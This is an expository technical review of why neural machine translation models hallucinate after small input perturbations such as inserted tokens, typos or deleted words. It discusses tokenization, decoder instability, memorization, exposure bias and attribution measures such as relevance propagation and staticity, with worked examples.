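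The proportions are more informative, provided that each perturbation was applied once to the same sentences. In that case, insertion produced about twice as many hallucinations as misspelling and almost five times as many as capitalization, even though it changed each sentence in only one place. Misspelling and capitalization were applied with a probability of 0.1, apparently per word. A probability of 0.1 per letter would have removed about 13 of the 132 letters in the sentence about Republicans, but it lost only 5. Applied per word, the same probability gives a 25-word sentence two or three misspellings on average. Capitalization often changes fewer words, since some of those it selects already begin with a capital. One extra token at the start of a sentence therefore seems more likely to cause a hallucination than two or three misspellings spread through it.

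A missing letter looks like a smaller change than an extra word to a person, but it can be a larger one for a model that uses byte pair encoding. The tokenizer applies the learned merges in order, and a missing character prevents every merge that depends on it. The following example uses an invented list of ten merges, with spaces between tokens.

| Merge | "Republicans" | "Repulicans" |
|---|---|---|
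| None yet | R e p u b l i c a n s | R e p u l i c a n s |
| a + n | R e p u b l i c an s | R e p u l i c an s |
| R + e | Re p u b l i c an s | Re p u l i c an s |
| i + c | Re p u b l ic an s | Re p u l ic an s |
| p + u | Re pu b l ic an s | Re pu l ic an s |
| b + l | Re pu bl ic an s | no match |
| an + s | Re pu bl ic ans | Re pu l ic ans |
| ic + ans | Re pu bl icans | Re pu l icans |
| pu + bl | Re publ icans | no match |
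| publ + icans | Re publicans | no match |
| Re + publicans | Republicans | no match |

"Republicans" becomes one token, while the misspelled "Repulicans" becomes four, making the sentence three tokens longer: "Re", "pu", "l" and "icans". Each piece appears in other words in the training data, but hardly ever in this order, and none of them refers to a political party. Xu and colleagues used 32,000 merges for English, so their model may well have split the word differently. A longer list of merges might, for example, combine "l" and "icans".

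A missing letter can also leave useful pieces. "Runing" could become "run" and "ing", which together are close to the intended meaning. Other deletions replace one familiar token with another. In the same sentence, "of" became "o", which is a valid token in almost any English vocabulary but means something else. The effect of a typo depends on which letter is missing and which merges the vocabulary contains.

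Capitalization works in a similar way. A model that distinguishes upper and lower case treats "election" and "Election" as different strings. If both are common, each may have its own token, and the model can learn that they mean nearly the same thing. If the capitalized form is rare, as "Emphasized" probably is outside headlines, the tokenizer may split it into several tokens. Capitalization may have produced the fewest hallucinations because many words appear capitalized often enough, at the start of sentences or in titles, to have a separate token for that form.

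Text entirely in capitals is a harder case because it breaks up nearly every word. Xu and colleagues give an example from a German–English model, where the source sentence was already in capitals and needed no perturbation. The sentence demands that everyone remain free to choose an occupation and a place of training and work. The model produced a garbled line, also in capitals, that begins with privacy and twice contains the nonexistent word "EXTRAINING". Raunak and colleagues converted all text to lower case first, so their models could not have failed for this reason. Lowercasing protects a model from unusual capitals, but it also removes information, such as the difference between the name "Brown" and the color.

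Word splitting explains why a single missing letter can confuse a model about a word, but not why parts of the sentence that kept all their familiar tokens, such as the clause about delegates, also disappear.

### Deleting a single letter or word

Typos can cause hallucinations even in a model that does not use word pieces. Shi, Grissom and Trinh tested character-level Transformers in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion* (2022). They trained the models on United Nations documents, in both directions between English and Chinese, with either 1 million or 10 million sentence pairs. From 2,000 test sentences, they selected those whose translations scored above 0.5 BLEU, a demanding standard. They then translated every version of each selected sentence with one character deleted. A second experiment did the same with whole words.

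If the new translation scored below 0.1, the researchers examined it by hand and assigned it to one of four types. All of their examples are short phrases that look like headings:

- A changed word. When "health" lost its "l" in "Occupational health and occupational risks", the model wrote "occupational ethics" and translated the rest correctly.
- Copying. When "Christian Peace Action Groups" lost the space between "Peace" and "Action", the model answered in English, with "Christian Peaction Groups".
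- Missing parts. When "Residential institutions: services for children" lost its first letter, only the services for children remained.
- An unrelated translation. When "Maternal breastfeeding" lost its first letter, the model wrote a Chinese phrase about raising funds for United Nations peacekeeping operations.

Shi and colleagues did not regard a changed word as severe in itself, and counted only the other three types as severe errors. Only the unrelated translations are clearly detached hallucinations. The numbers were small throughout:

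| Direction | Training pairs | Deleted unit | Trials | Severe errors | Severe errors per 10,000 trials | Unrelated translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 1 million | Character | 14,722 | 18 | 12.2 | 3 |
| English–Chinese | 10 million | Character | 30,079 | 33 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Chinese–English | 1 million | Character | 11,093 | 6 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Chinese–English | 10 million | Character | 14,031 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
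| English–Chinese | 1 million | Word | 2,521 | 8 | 31.7 | 5 |
| English–Chinese | 10 million | Word | 4,945 | 9 | 18.2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English | 1 million | Word | 6,666 | 8 | 12.0 | 6 |
| Chinese–English | 10 million | Word | 8,461 | 10 | 11.8 | 9 |

Across all four models, deleting one character produced 4 unrelated translations in 69,925 trials, or about 1 in 17,500. Deleting one word produced 22 in 22,593, or about 1 in 1,000. Deleting a word thus caused unrelated translations about 17 times as often, even though it leaves the remaining words correctly spelled. It also removes more information than deleting a character, so the translation can legitimately change somewhat, but it should not be about something else entirely.

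The rates per sentence were also low. In the first row of the table, the researchers tried about 42 deletions on each of 351 sentences. The 18 severe errors affected at most about 5 percent of these sentences, and the unrelated translations affected less than 1 percent. The conditions favored the models, because the test sentences came from the same collection of documents as the training data and the models had translated them very well.

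The manual check showed that a low score is not proof of a hallucination. For the first model, 96 translations scored below 0.1 after a character deletion, but 78 of them only had a changed word and 3 had nothing to do with the source. An automatic count at this limit would have exaggerated the number of unrelated translations by a factor of 32. The exaggeration is probably smaller in other studies, because this limit is looser than the 0.03 that Xu and colleagues applied and short headings make low scores more likely.

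Shi and colleagues traced the copying errors to the training data. Chinese documents sometimes leave foreign names in Latin letters, and a model trained on them learns to sometimes copy English text. With ten times as much training data, copying errors after character deletions rose from 10 to 33. The researchers then removed every pair with English letters on the Chinese side from the smaller collection and trained a new model on the remaining 831,941 pairs. This model made no copying errors, but it still produced 2 unrelated translations and 3 with missing parts. Copying and detachment therefore seem to have different causes, even though some definitions count both as hallucinations.

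The rate of severe errors was lower with a larger training set in all four comparisons, as the paper concludes, but two of the differences are slight. When the researchers deleted words from Chinese sentences, the rate fell only from 12.0 to 11.8 per 10,000, and the number of unrelated translations rose from 6 to 9. These counts are too small to show whether more data protects a model from detached hallucinations.

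The average loss of quality also predicted severe errors poorly. Deleting words lowered the average BLEU score most for the two English–Chinese models, by 0.29 and 0.26, compared with 0.20 for both Chinese–English models. Yet 15 of the 22 unrelated translations came from Chinese–English models. The researchers took the weak link between average quality loss and severe errors as a sign that such errors are a separate phenomenon from ordinary mistranslation.

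These results show that the splitting of words cannot explain every hallucination caused by a typo. To a character-based model, "aternal" is "Maternal" with one token missing, not a set of unusual word pieces, but the model still produced the phrase about peacekeeping. Word pieces may still make typos more likely to cause hallucinations, since this happened in only 4 of almost 70,000 trials. This rate cannot be compared directly with the results for Xu and colleagues' misspellings, because they often removed several letters from a sentence, accepted weaker first translations, and did not report how many sentences of the right length they had tried.

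## Why can one extra token have such a large effect?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why one change can spoil the translation of a whole sentence: a small disturbance grows inside the decoder, the model has memorized the vulnerable sentences, and normal training leaves the decoder unable to recover from a wrong start. Experiments with perturbed sentences give the most support to memorization, but they do not prove that it is the cause.

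### Instability in the decoder

Agarwal and colleagues could study the decoder of their recurrent models as a system that moves from one state to the next. At each step it computes a new state from the old state s, the token it has just produced, y, and the weighted average c of the source that attention supplies:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, yₜ, cₜ)

Suppose that an inserted token shifts the decoder's state by a tiny amount δ₀. The next step turns this into a shift δ₁, which may be larger or smaller, and so on. If the difference grows by half at every step, it will be about 58 times as large after ten steps. If it shrinks by a fifth at every step, only about a tenth of it will remain. A standard way to measure stability is to take the average growth rate over T steps:

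λ = (1/T) ln(|δ_T| / |δ₀|)

Small disturbances die out when the rate λ is negative and grow when it is positive. Mathematicians call this rate the Lyapunov exponent when it is measured for very small disturbances over a very long time. A system is chaotic if its Lyapunov exponent is positive and its state stays within bounds.

Agarwal and colleagues report that networks that hallucinate have recognizable signatures in the decoder's stability measures and in the attention weights. This fits the idea of a growing disturbance, but the instability could also be a result of the failure. If attention stops supplying useful information about the source, the decoder's states will change differently from then on, whatever caused the failure.

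Gradual growth also doesn't fit the timing. If a disturbance took ten steps to become important, the translation would begin correctly and go wrong later, and the two-threshold test does not count such cases. The hallucinations it does count differ from the earlier translation almost from the first word, as the notice about comments did. The disturbance must therefore be large by the time the decoder chooses its first tokens. In a recurrent model it could have grown in the encoder, which takes one step per source token, but then the decoder would not be the main source of the hallucination.

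Two remedies followed from the idea of instability, according to *Hallucination*. In one, the researchers tied the initial state of the decoder to the last step of the encoder. The decoder then starts from a state that depends on the source sentence. In the other, they replaced the usual recurrent cells, known as LSTM cells, with cells from a "chaos-free network". Such a cell updates its state h from an input x as follows:

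hₜ = θₜ ⊙ tanh(hₜ₋₁) + ηₜ ⊙ tanh(W xₜ)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and θₜ and ηₜ are gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Without input, the second term vanishes and the first can only shrink, so the state and any difference between two states approach zero.

If chaotic dynamics caused the hallucinations, the chaos-free network should have hallucinated less than the basic model, but *Hallucination* reports that it hallucinated significantly more. The paper does not single out any benefit from tying the decoder's initial state. The most effective change, which was unrelated to dynamics, was adding a perturbed copy of every training sentence, doubling the training set. The resulting model hallucinated less when the inserted tokens and positions were of the kinds it had seen in training. This looks more like learning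 to ignore particular insertions than becoming more stable in general.

Raunak and colleagues reasonably call these attempts to engineer a solution inconclusive. The chaos-free network is evidence against chaos inside the cell as the explanation, but the decoder also takes its own output as input. If a small difference in the state changes one token, the two runs receive different inputs from then on and can diverge even if the cell alone would bring them together. Replacing the cells also changes how well a model learns to translate, which could itself affect hallucination.

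The original explanation does not apply directly to Transformers, which have no running state but also hallucinate after insertions. Both Transformers and recurrent models use the tokens they have already produced to predict the next one, so an explanation that covers both has to involve this feedback or something the models learn from their data.

### Memorized sentences

Raunak and colleagues proposed that the training sentences a model has memorized are the most likely to produce hallucinations when perturbed.

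Their hypothesis draws on the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's 2020 long-tail theory of why memorization can be useful. Natural data contain some common types of example and many rare ones, which form the long tail. A training set may include only one example of a rare type, and a learning algorithm can't determine from that example whether the type will occur again or the example is a mistake. An algorithm that ignores all such examples will fail whenever a rare type does occur again. If a tenth of new sentences belonged to types with only one training example, for instance, the algorithm could translate at most 90 percent of new sentences correctly. Memorizing single examples can therefore be necessary for accuracy close to the best possible.

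To find out which sentences a model has memorized, researchers compare models that had a sentence in their training data with models that did not. For a learning algorithm A, a training set S and a sentence pair i, with source xᵢ and human translation yᵢ, the memorization value is

mem(A, S, i) = E[M(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)], for h trained on S, − E[M(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)], for h trained on S without i

where h is a trained model, h(xᵢ) is its translation, M is a score for how well that translation matches the human one, and E is the average over many training runs. If models that had seen a pair scored 0.95 on it and models that had not seen it scored 0.35, its value would be 0.60.

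Training new models for every sentence would take far too much computation, so Raunak and colleagues trained ten Transformers, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs in a German–English collection of talks. On average, about six of the models had seen any given pair and four had not. The researchers left out pairs that nine or all ten models had seen, which should have removed only about 7 percent of the collection.

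They used these values to choose the 100 most memorized sentences and compared them with 100 random ones in the test with 30 inserted tokens. They repeated this with three versions of M: BLEU; chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences; and exact match, which gives credit only if the output is identical to the human translation.

| Score used for memorization | Set | Sentences with at least one hallucination | Hallucinations in total | Share of 3,000 trials |
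|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Memorized | 51 | 431 | 14% |
| chrF | Random | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| BLEU | Memorized | 42 | 180 | 6% |
| BLEU | Random | 2 | 2 | 0.07% |
| Exact match | Memorized | 8 | 30 | 1% |
| Exact match | Random | 4 | 5 | 0.17% |

The last column is based on the assumption that all 100 sentences in a set passed the first quality threshold. Some of the random sentences may have failed it, but even if half had, the difference for chrF and BLEU would still be very large. For exact match, the difference between 8 sentences and 4 could easily be due to chance.

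Two further checks support the main result. The number of hallucinations rose as the researchers raised the minimum memorization value of the sentences they sampled. Because an average over only two models is a rough estimate, they also repeated the comparison with sentences that more of the models had not seen in training. The large difference remained, and the random set produced no hallucinations once every sentence was unseen by at least four models.

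### What the attention weights add

Raunak and colleagues also compared the cross-attention of the two sets in the last layer of the decoder, apparently for the unaltered sentences. One of their measures was entropy, which describes how widely attention is spread. For weights a₁, …, aₙ on n source tokens it is

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

It is zero when all the weight falls on one token and reaches its maximum, log n, when every token receives the same weight.

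| Attention measure | Memorized | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.85 | 2.70 |
| Entropy of diagonal attention | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Average weight on the last source token | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If these entropies were calculated with natural logarithms, attention for the random sentences had the same entropy as an even spread over about 15 tokens, compared with about 6 for the memorized sentences. Earlier studies found similarly concentrated attention in hallucinated translations, and Raunak and colleagues take this similarity as further evidence that memorization and hallucination are linked.

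However, the comparison doesn't adjust for sentence length. Attention over a short sentence has a lower maximum entropy, and evenly spread attention gives the last token a larger share. Several of the most memorized examples in the study are short, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", so length could account for part of the difference. If the model does concentrate its attention on a few tokens in these sentences before any perturbation, and still translates them well, concentrated attention isn't enough to cause a hallucination.

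### Is memorization the cause?

Some of the correlation found in the experiment may come from how the two quantities are measured. A high memorization value means that models trained without the pair produce something quite different from the human translation. If a pair has a memorization value of 0.82, measured with chrF, those models cannot have scored more than 0.18 on average. If an inserted token only cancels the effect of having seen the sentence, the model should translate about as badly as one that never saw it. Its output would then have little in common with the memorized translation, which is what the two-threshold test checks for.

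This would also explain why the contrast is weaker with the other scores. An exact-match value can be high because models trained without the pair get a single word wrong, and an output with one wrong word would never fall below the second threshold. Raunak and colleagues note that the difference narrows as the score becomes coarser, which fits this explanation.

Some of the cases may also be false alarms. The human translation of the "mjam" sentence, which has a memorization value of 0.94, is "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". If the model had produced "yum, yum, yum, yum" after an insertion, the two outputs would have shared no word pair, and the test would have flagged a good translation. The study does not report a manual check of the 431 cases, so it is unknown how many were false alarms.

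Another objection is that highly memorized sentences may simply be odd and would be fragile in any model. Other examples from the top 100 include a line of powers of two and a rule about adding even and odd numbers. *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) describes such sentences more systematically, using memorization measurements for 5 million sentence pairs, 1 million each from English into five other languages. Pairs with high values tended to be longer and to contain rare words and words that the tokenizer split into more pieces. The strongest of these correlations, −0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, was between memorization and the frequency of the rarest token in the human translation.

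Rarity may therefore play a different role than in many descriptions of the effect. The memorization experiment inserted only common tokens, but the sentences that collapsed may have contained rare words. A common token could be enough to disrupt a translation that the model learned from a single unusual example.

Dankers and colleagues also repeated part of the perturbation experiment with English–Dutch models. To estimate memorization, they trained 40 models, each on a random half of the million pairs. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the tokens of the human translation, rather than by how much its output overlapped with that translation. The values from two groups of 20 models had a correlation of 0.94. The researchers then trained further models, each time leaving out a different small group of pairs, and searched for hallucinations in 1,000 sentences by inserting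 each of more than 300 tokens at four positions, as in the 2018 experiments.

Hallucinations again came disproportionately from sentences with high memorization values in models that had trained on those sentences, but not in models trained on other data. This is the best evidence against the idea that the sentences are merely odd, because odd sentences should be fragile for every model. Difficulty alone is also an unlikely explanation, because Guerreiro and colleagues found only a weak link between the quality of the original translation and later hallucination.

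But the comparison with other models may be less informative than it looks. A model that has not trained on a sentence with a high memorization value will, by definition, tend to translate it badly. If its translation before the perturbation falls below the quality threshold, the sentence is excluded from the test and can't count as a hallucination. The association could therefore disappear even if the sentences were just as sensitive to perturbation.

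Dankers and colleagues also found that memorized pairs improve a model overall. Leaving them out of the training data tended to lower translation quality and increase the share of sentences on which the model could be made to hallucinate. Models trained on pairs from a region with higher predicted memorization hallucinated less than models trained on a random selection. This agrees with the long-tail theory, in which memorized examples help with other rare cases. Deleting memorized pairs to reduce hallucinations could therefore increase them.

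### How an insertion could disable a memory

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, suggest a mechanism that would make the correlation more convincing. They searched the training data of an English–German Transformer, trained on 48 million sentence pairs, for source sentences whose training translation the model could reproduce exactly when given at most three-quarters of the source. They call this extractive memorization, and found 520 cases among about 208,000 training sentences. One was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", which the training data paired with a German sentence that leaves out the Spanish courses. The model produced the same German sentence when they replaced "Spanish" with "University", "Short" or "Summer".

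The researchers then used a language model to replace one word at a time with another that fit the context. When they changed a word after the part that had been enough to trigger the memorized translation, the model still produced that translation 52 percent of the time. It did so 17 percent of the time when they changed an earlier word, and 8 percent when they changed the first word. With "You study in Peru? Spanish Courses", the German output included the courses. Raunak and Menezes suppose that the opening of a sentence works as a trigger, and that changing it takes the model out of its "memorization mode". This would help explain why insertions at the front of a sentence are so effective.

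Losing the memorized translation did not usually lead to a hallucination. In another test, Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark in front of each of the 520 sentences and removed it from the output. This produced new translations for 339 of them, which scored 84 on an automatic measure of quality, compared with 55 for the memorized ones. In the training data, for example, the German version of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" lacked the last two words, and adding the exclamation mark restored them. The researchers had tried five symbols and reported the best, so 339 is a favorable figure, but the test shows that one extra token can also improve a translation.

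The two results are consistent if the effect of an insertion depends on how well the model could translate the sentence without having memorized it. Most of the 520 sentences were easy to translate, and their memorized translations were poor. But models that had not seen the sentences with the highest memorization values translated them badly. An insertion may stop the model from using what it memorized in both cases, but cause serious errors only in the second. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the two studies defined memorization differently. In language models, sentences that researchers find by extraction tend to follow templates, while those with high memorization values tend to be rare.

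A causal test would have to change how much a model memorizes and then count hallucinations on the same perturbed sentences. Raunak and colleagues suggest, but did not try, two ways to reduce memorization: adding training examples similar to the memorized ones, so that the memorized ones are no longer rare, and using training methods that resist memorization.

The closest later work is *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025). In this kind of distillation, a large "teacher" model translates the training sentences and a smaller "student" learns from its translations. Students had a 57 percent higher rate of extractive memorization than models of the same size trained on the original data. They also produced 31 percent more oscillatory hallucinations on average and about 14 percent more repeated outputs of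 the kind that often indicates detachment. Memorization and hallucination therefore increased together, but the models were translating unaltered text.

The same study suggests that memorization and hallucinations do not always rise and fall together. Dankers and Raunak briefly trained the teacher further on high-quality examples before using it to train the student. The student's oscillatory hallucinations fell by 59 percent and its extractive memorization by 24 percent. With random examples instead, memorization fell by 12 percent while oscillatory hallucinations rose by 10 percent, but these two changes varied too much between language pairs to be reliable. Still, the large drop in hallucinations may be due more to better training data than to less memorization. No experiment up to 2026 appears to have reduced memorization and then tested the model with perturbed sentences.

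Memorization of whole sentences also does not explain the hallucinations on test sentences, including those from 2018. A model may have memorized parts of a test sentence, or a similar sentence, but the memorization value applies only to complete training pairs and does not measure memorization of fragments.

### A decoder that cannot recover from a wrong start

If an insertion disables a memory, that alone would not explain why the model produces fluent text about something else instead of a clumsy translation about the right subject. The cause may be exposure bias: in training the decoder continues correct partial translations, but in use it has to continue its own output. It may therefore learn to rely too much on the preceding words and, after a wrong start, follow them instead of the source.

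*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* tests this idea on text from unfamiliar subject areas. The researchers trained German–English models on medical texts and applied them to software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. People who knew both languages judged 33 to 35 percent of translations from the new areas to be at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1 to 2 percent for medical texts. One model produced "Do not drive or use machines", a stock warning from medicine leaflets, when translating a verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth.

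To reduce exposure bias, the researchers continued the training with minimum risk training. The model generates several candidate translations ỹ of a source sentence x, and training lowers the expected loss

R = Σ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a candidate, relative to the others, and Δ is 1 minus the BLEU overlap with the human translation y. The model thus learns from sequences that it has produced itself, including bad ones. Hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts fell from 35 to 29 percent in one version of the model and from 33 to 26 percent in another. These reductions are statistically significant, but most of the hallucinations remained. Either exposure bias is only one of several causes, or a short period of additional training removes only part of it.

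A second analysis shows more precisely how a hallucination could develop. For each source sentence from the new areas, the researchers compared the token probabilities of the human translation with those of a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical texts. The standard model gave the human translation clearly higher probabilities only at the first few steps. After that, it gave the distractor's tokens about the same probability, even though the distractor was unrelated to the source.

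The consequences are easiest to see in the ratio between the total probabilities of an unrelated output and an adequate one:

P(unrelated) / P(adequate) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

where rₜ is the ratio of the two probabilities at step t. In an invented case, let r₁ be 1/50 and all the later ratios be 1. The adequate translation is then 50 times as probable, however long the sentence is. If an inserted token raises r₁ to 2 and changes nothing else, the unrelated output becomes twice as probable. A disturbance at one step decides the whole sentence because no later step corrects it.

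If exposure bias is the cause, an insertion should be dangerous when it weakens the model's preference for the right first tokens. Several observations fit this explanation. Hallucinations usually differ from the translation of the unperturbed sentence from the start, and they often resemble stock phrases from the training data. Beam search, which can keep a second candidate for the first token, also made insertions less harmful in the 2018 experiments. Exposure bias could also explain why the hallucination rate per trial is so low. The standard model preferred the right first tokens by a much wider margin on familiar text than on unfamiliar text, so most insertions in familiar text would not overturn that preference.

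Exposure bias is a better explanation for why a hallucination continues than for why it begins. Something else has to make the first tokens uncertain, and the loss of a memorized translation is one candidate. The explanation also depends on how little the decoder uses the source after a wrong start, which attribution methods can measure directly.

No one seems to have tested these predictions on perturbed source sentences. One test would be to count the hallucinations that the same insertions cause before and after minimum risk training. Another would be to perturb a sentence, force the decoder to begin with the first three or four tokens of its earlier good translation, and let it continue. Most translations should recover if the wrong start is the problem, but they should drift away from the source again if the insertion has also damaged the encoder's representation of the rest of the sentence.

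## How does the model use the source sentence while it hallucinates?

If exposure bias explains these hallucinations, the decoder should follow its own words after a wrong start and make little use of the source. Attribution methods can test this because they divide the credit for each predicted token between the source tokens and the translation so far. Xu and colleagues compared hallucinations with good translations of nearly the same sentences, and the results only partly fit the prediction. The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations, but its contribution came from much the same tokens at every step, whereas in a good translation it shifts from one part of the sentence to another.

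### Why attention weights can mislead

The model computes a cross-attention weight for every source token at every step. These weights always add up to 1 across the source, so they don't measure how much the source matters compared with the translation so far. Each decoder layer adds the result of cross-attention to a vector that comes through a residual connection and carries information about the translation so far. If the result of cross-attention is small, the source has little influence in that layer, however the weights are distributed.

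A large weight can also have a small effect, because the model multiplies it by the token's value vector, which can be short. Suppose the end-of-sentence token, which marks where the source stops, has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while the word "delegates" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The end-of-sentence token then adds a vector of length 0.08, and "delegates" adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

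Ferrando and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021), which found that the value vectors of the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark have almost no length. Attention weights on these tokens tend to rise when the model predicts something that depends mainly on the translation so far, such as a particle or the last piece of a word. In their own models, Ferrando and colleagues found that more attention to the end-of-sentence token went together with a larger contribution from the residual connection in almost every layer. They conclude that the model uses this token to skip the source sentence at steps where the source is not needed.

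Another complication is that cross-attention weights apply to the encoder's vectors, which mix information from the whole sentence. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that a source token contributes only 41 percent of the final encoder vector at its own position in their German–English model, and about 47 percent in a multilingual model. When the model attends to the position of "delegates", part of the information it receives therefore comes from other words.

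Ferrando and colleagues also compared attention weights with 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The weights had an alignment error rate of 47.7 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for the researchers' own measure of contribution. Both rates are high, but human alignments are an imperfect standard because a model may have good reason to use words other than the one it is translating.

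### How relevance propagation divides a prediction

Layerwise relevance propagation is an attribution method that researchers first developed for image recognition. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended it to Transformers. The method starts with the score the model gives to its most probable next token and passes this score back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. If unit j in one layer has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i that feeds into it receives a share:

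Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢⱼ Rⱼ, where Σᵢ vᵢⱼ = 1

Because the shares add up to 1, the total relevance doesn't change as it is passed along. In the version Voita's and Xu's groups used, only inputs that contribute positively receive a share. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, the first receives three-quarters of the unit's relevance, the second a quarter, and the third nothing. Attention and some other operations use a more complicated formula, but the total still stays the same.

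At every decoder layer, part of the relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder and eventually reaches the source tokens. The rest reaches the tokens of the translation so far. Xu and colleagues write the result for step t as

Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₜ₎ Rₜ(yⱼ) = 1

where Rₜ(xᵢ) is the contribution of source token xᵢ and Rₜ(yⱼ) that of an earlier token of the translation. The first sum is the total source contribution. If it is 0.7, the method assigns 70 percent of the prediction to the source and 30 percent to the translation so far.

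In ordinary translation, the total source contribution is 1 for the first token, since there is no earlier text, and then decreases. Voita and colleagues suggest that as the partial translation grows, it becomes clearer which source tokens to use, while fluency depends on more earlier words. The contribution also drops sharply when the model predicts the end of the sentence.

The source contribution measures the source's influence on the translation, not whether the model understood the source correctly, so a misread word can contribute a great deal to a wrong translation. It also counts only positive inputs, which leaves out any source tokens that made the chosen word less likely. Voita and colleagues tried giving negative inputs equal weight, but rejected this because the resulting maps of contributions looked unreasonable. The numbers therefore depend partly on a convention, and are most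 useful for comparing outputs under the same rules.

### Three hypotheses about the source

Xu and colleagues used relevance propagation to test three hypotheses about what happens during a hallucination:

- **Low source contribution.** The model relies too much on the translation so far and too little on the source. Xu and colleagues take this hypothesis from Voita's group.
- **Local source contribution.** The model relies on a small subset of the source tokens throughout the translation. This idea comes from the attention weights that Agarwal and colleagues studied in their recurrent models. Voita and colleagues describe the pattern as almost all the attention falling on uninformative tokens, such as the end-of-sentence token and punctuation.
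- **Static source contribution.** The distribution of contributions over the source tokens hardly changes from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues formulated this hypothesis after earlier studies had found that attention returns to the same tokens during hallucinations and other poor translations.

The static hypothesis does not specify how many source tokens the model uses or how much they contribute in total. A model could draw heavily on every source word and still be static if each word's share stayed the same at every step.

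To find out which tokens the model uses over a whole translation, Xu and colleagues calculate a normalized contribution for each one. With n source tokens and T steps, it is

R̄(xᵢ) = (1/T) Σₜ [n Rₜ(xᵢ) / Σₖ Rₜ(xₖ)]

Dividing by the total source contribution removes the effect of how much the model uses the source at each step. Multiplying by n makes the average over all tokens equal to 1, so a token with a value of 2 contributes twice as much as the average token. The *high-contribution ratio* is the proportion of source tokens with a normalized contribution above a chosen threshold. A low ratio means that a few tokens provide most of the source contribution.

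*Staticity* measures how little the distribution changes. The researchers divide the translation into segments of k tokens and take the average vector of source contributions in each segment. They then compute the cosine similarity between neighboring segments,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and average the results. Since contributions are never negative here, the similarity ranges from 0, when two segments use entirely different tokens, to 1, when they use all tokens in the same proportions.

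### A worked example

Suppose a source sentence has three tokens, and we look at three consecutive steps after the start of the translation. The numbers in parentheses are invented values for the contributions of the three source tokens.

| Step | Good translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) |

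With segments of one token, the similarity between steps 2 and 3 of the good translation is

(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.15 / 0.51 ≈ 0.29

The similarity between steps 3 and 4 is the same, so the staticity is 0.29. For the hallucination, the two similarities are about 0.976 and 0.984, which gives a staticity of 0.98. The other measures are as follows:

| Measure | Good translation | Hallucination |
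|---|---|---|
| Total source contribution at each step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Normalized contributions | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 2.11, 0.44, 0.44 |
| Tokens with a normalized contribution above 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Staticity | 0.29 | 0.98 |

The total source contribution cannot distinguish these translations, but the other measures can. Every step of the good translation also depends mainly on one source token, but a different one each time, so the average contributions are even. The high-contribution ratio detects concentration only when it stays on the same source token. This ratio therefore overlaps with staticity, so the two results are not fully independent evidence.

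Segment length matters when a translation repeats itself. If the model alternates between the first two vectors of the good translation, the similarity between consecutive steps is only 0.29. With two-token segments, every segment's average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so the staticity is 1. Xu and colleagues calculated staticity for segments of one, two and three tokens and kept the highest value for each output.

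### What happened in the perturbed pairs

Xu and colleagues applied these measures to their 2,200 pairs of good and hallucinated translations. Each source sentence had 30 tokens, and they analyzed at most the first 15 tokens of each output.

The total source contribution was on average about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, while the low source contribution hypothesis predicts that it would be lower. Xu and colleagues call this difference slight, but it is a tenth of the total contribution to the prediction.

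The end-of-sentence token accounted for a similar share of the source contribution in hallucinations (10.8 percent) and good translations (11.2 percent). If 30 tokens contributed equally, each would account for about 3.3 percent, so the model used this token heavily in both cases. Voita and colleagues also found that it influences ordinary translations more than any other source token, perhaps because it helps the model track how much of the sentence is left.

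These percentages do not directly contradict the attention patterns in the recurrent models. If attending to the end-of-sentence token is a way to skip the source, the token could have a large attention weight but contribute little, and the total source contribution could fall. The total did not fall, so there is no sign that the model skipped the source more than usual when translating the perturbed sentences.

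The evidence was stronger for the other two hypotheses. The following table gives standardized differences, which are the differences between the averages for hallucinations and good translations, divided by a standard deviation. All are statistically significant.

| Measure | Calculated from | Repetitive hallucinations | Relatively fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-contribution ratio | Relevance propagation | −1.05 | −1.13 |
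| High-contribution ratio | Attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity | Relevance propagation | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity | Attention weights | +1.92 | −1.10 |

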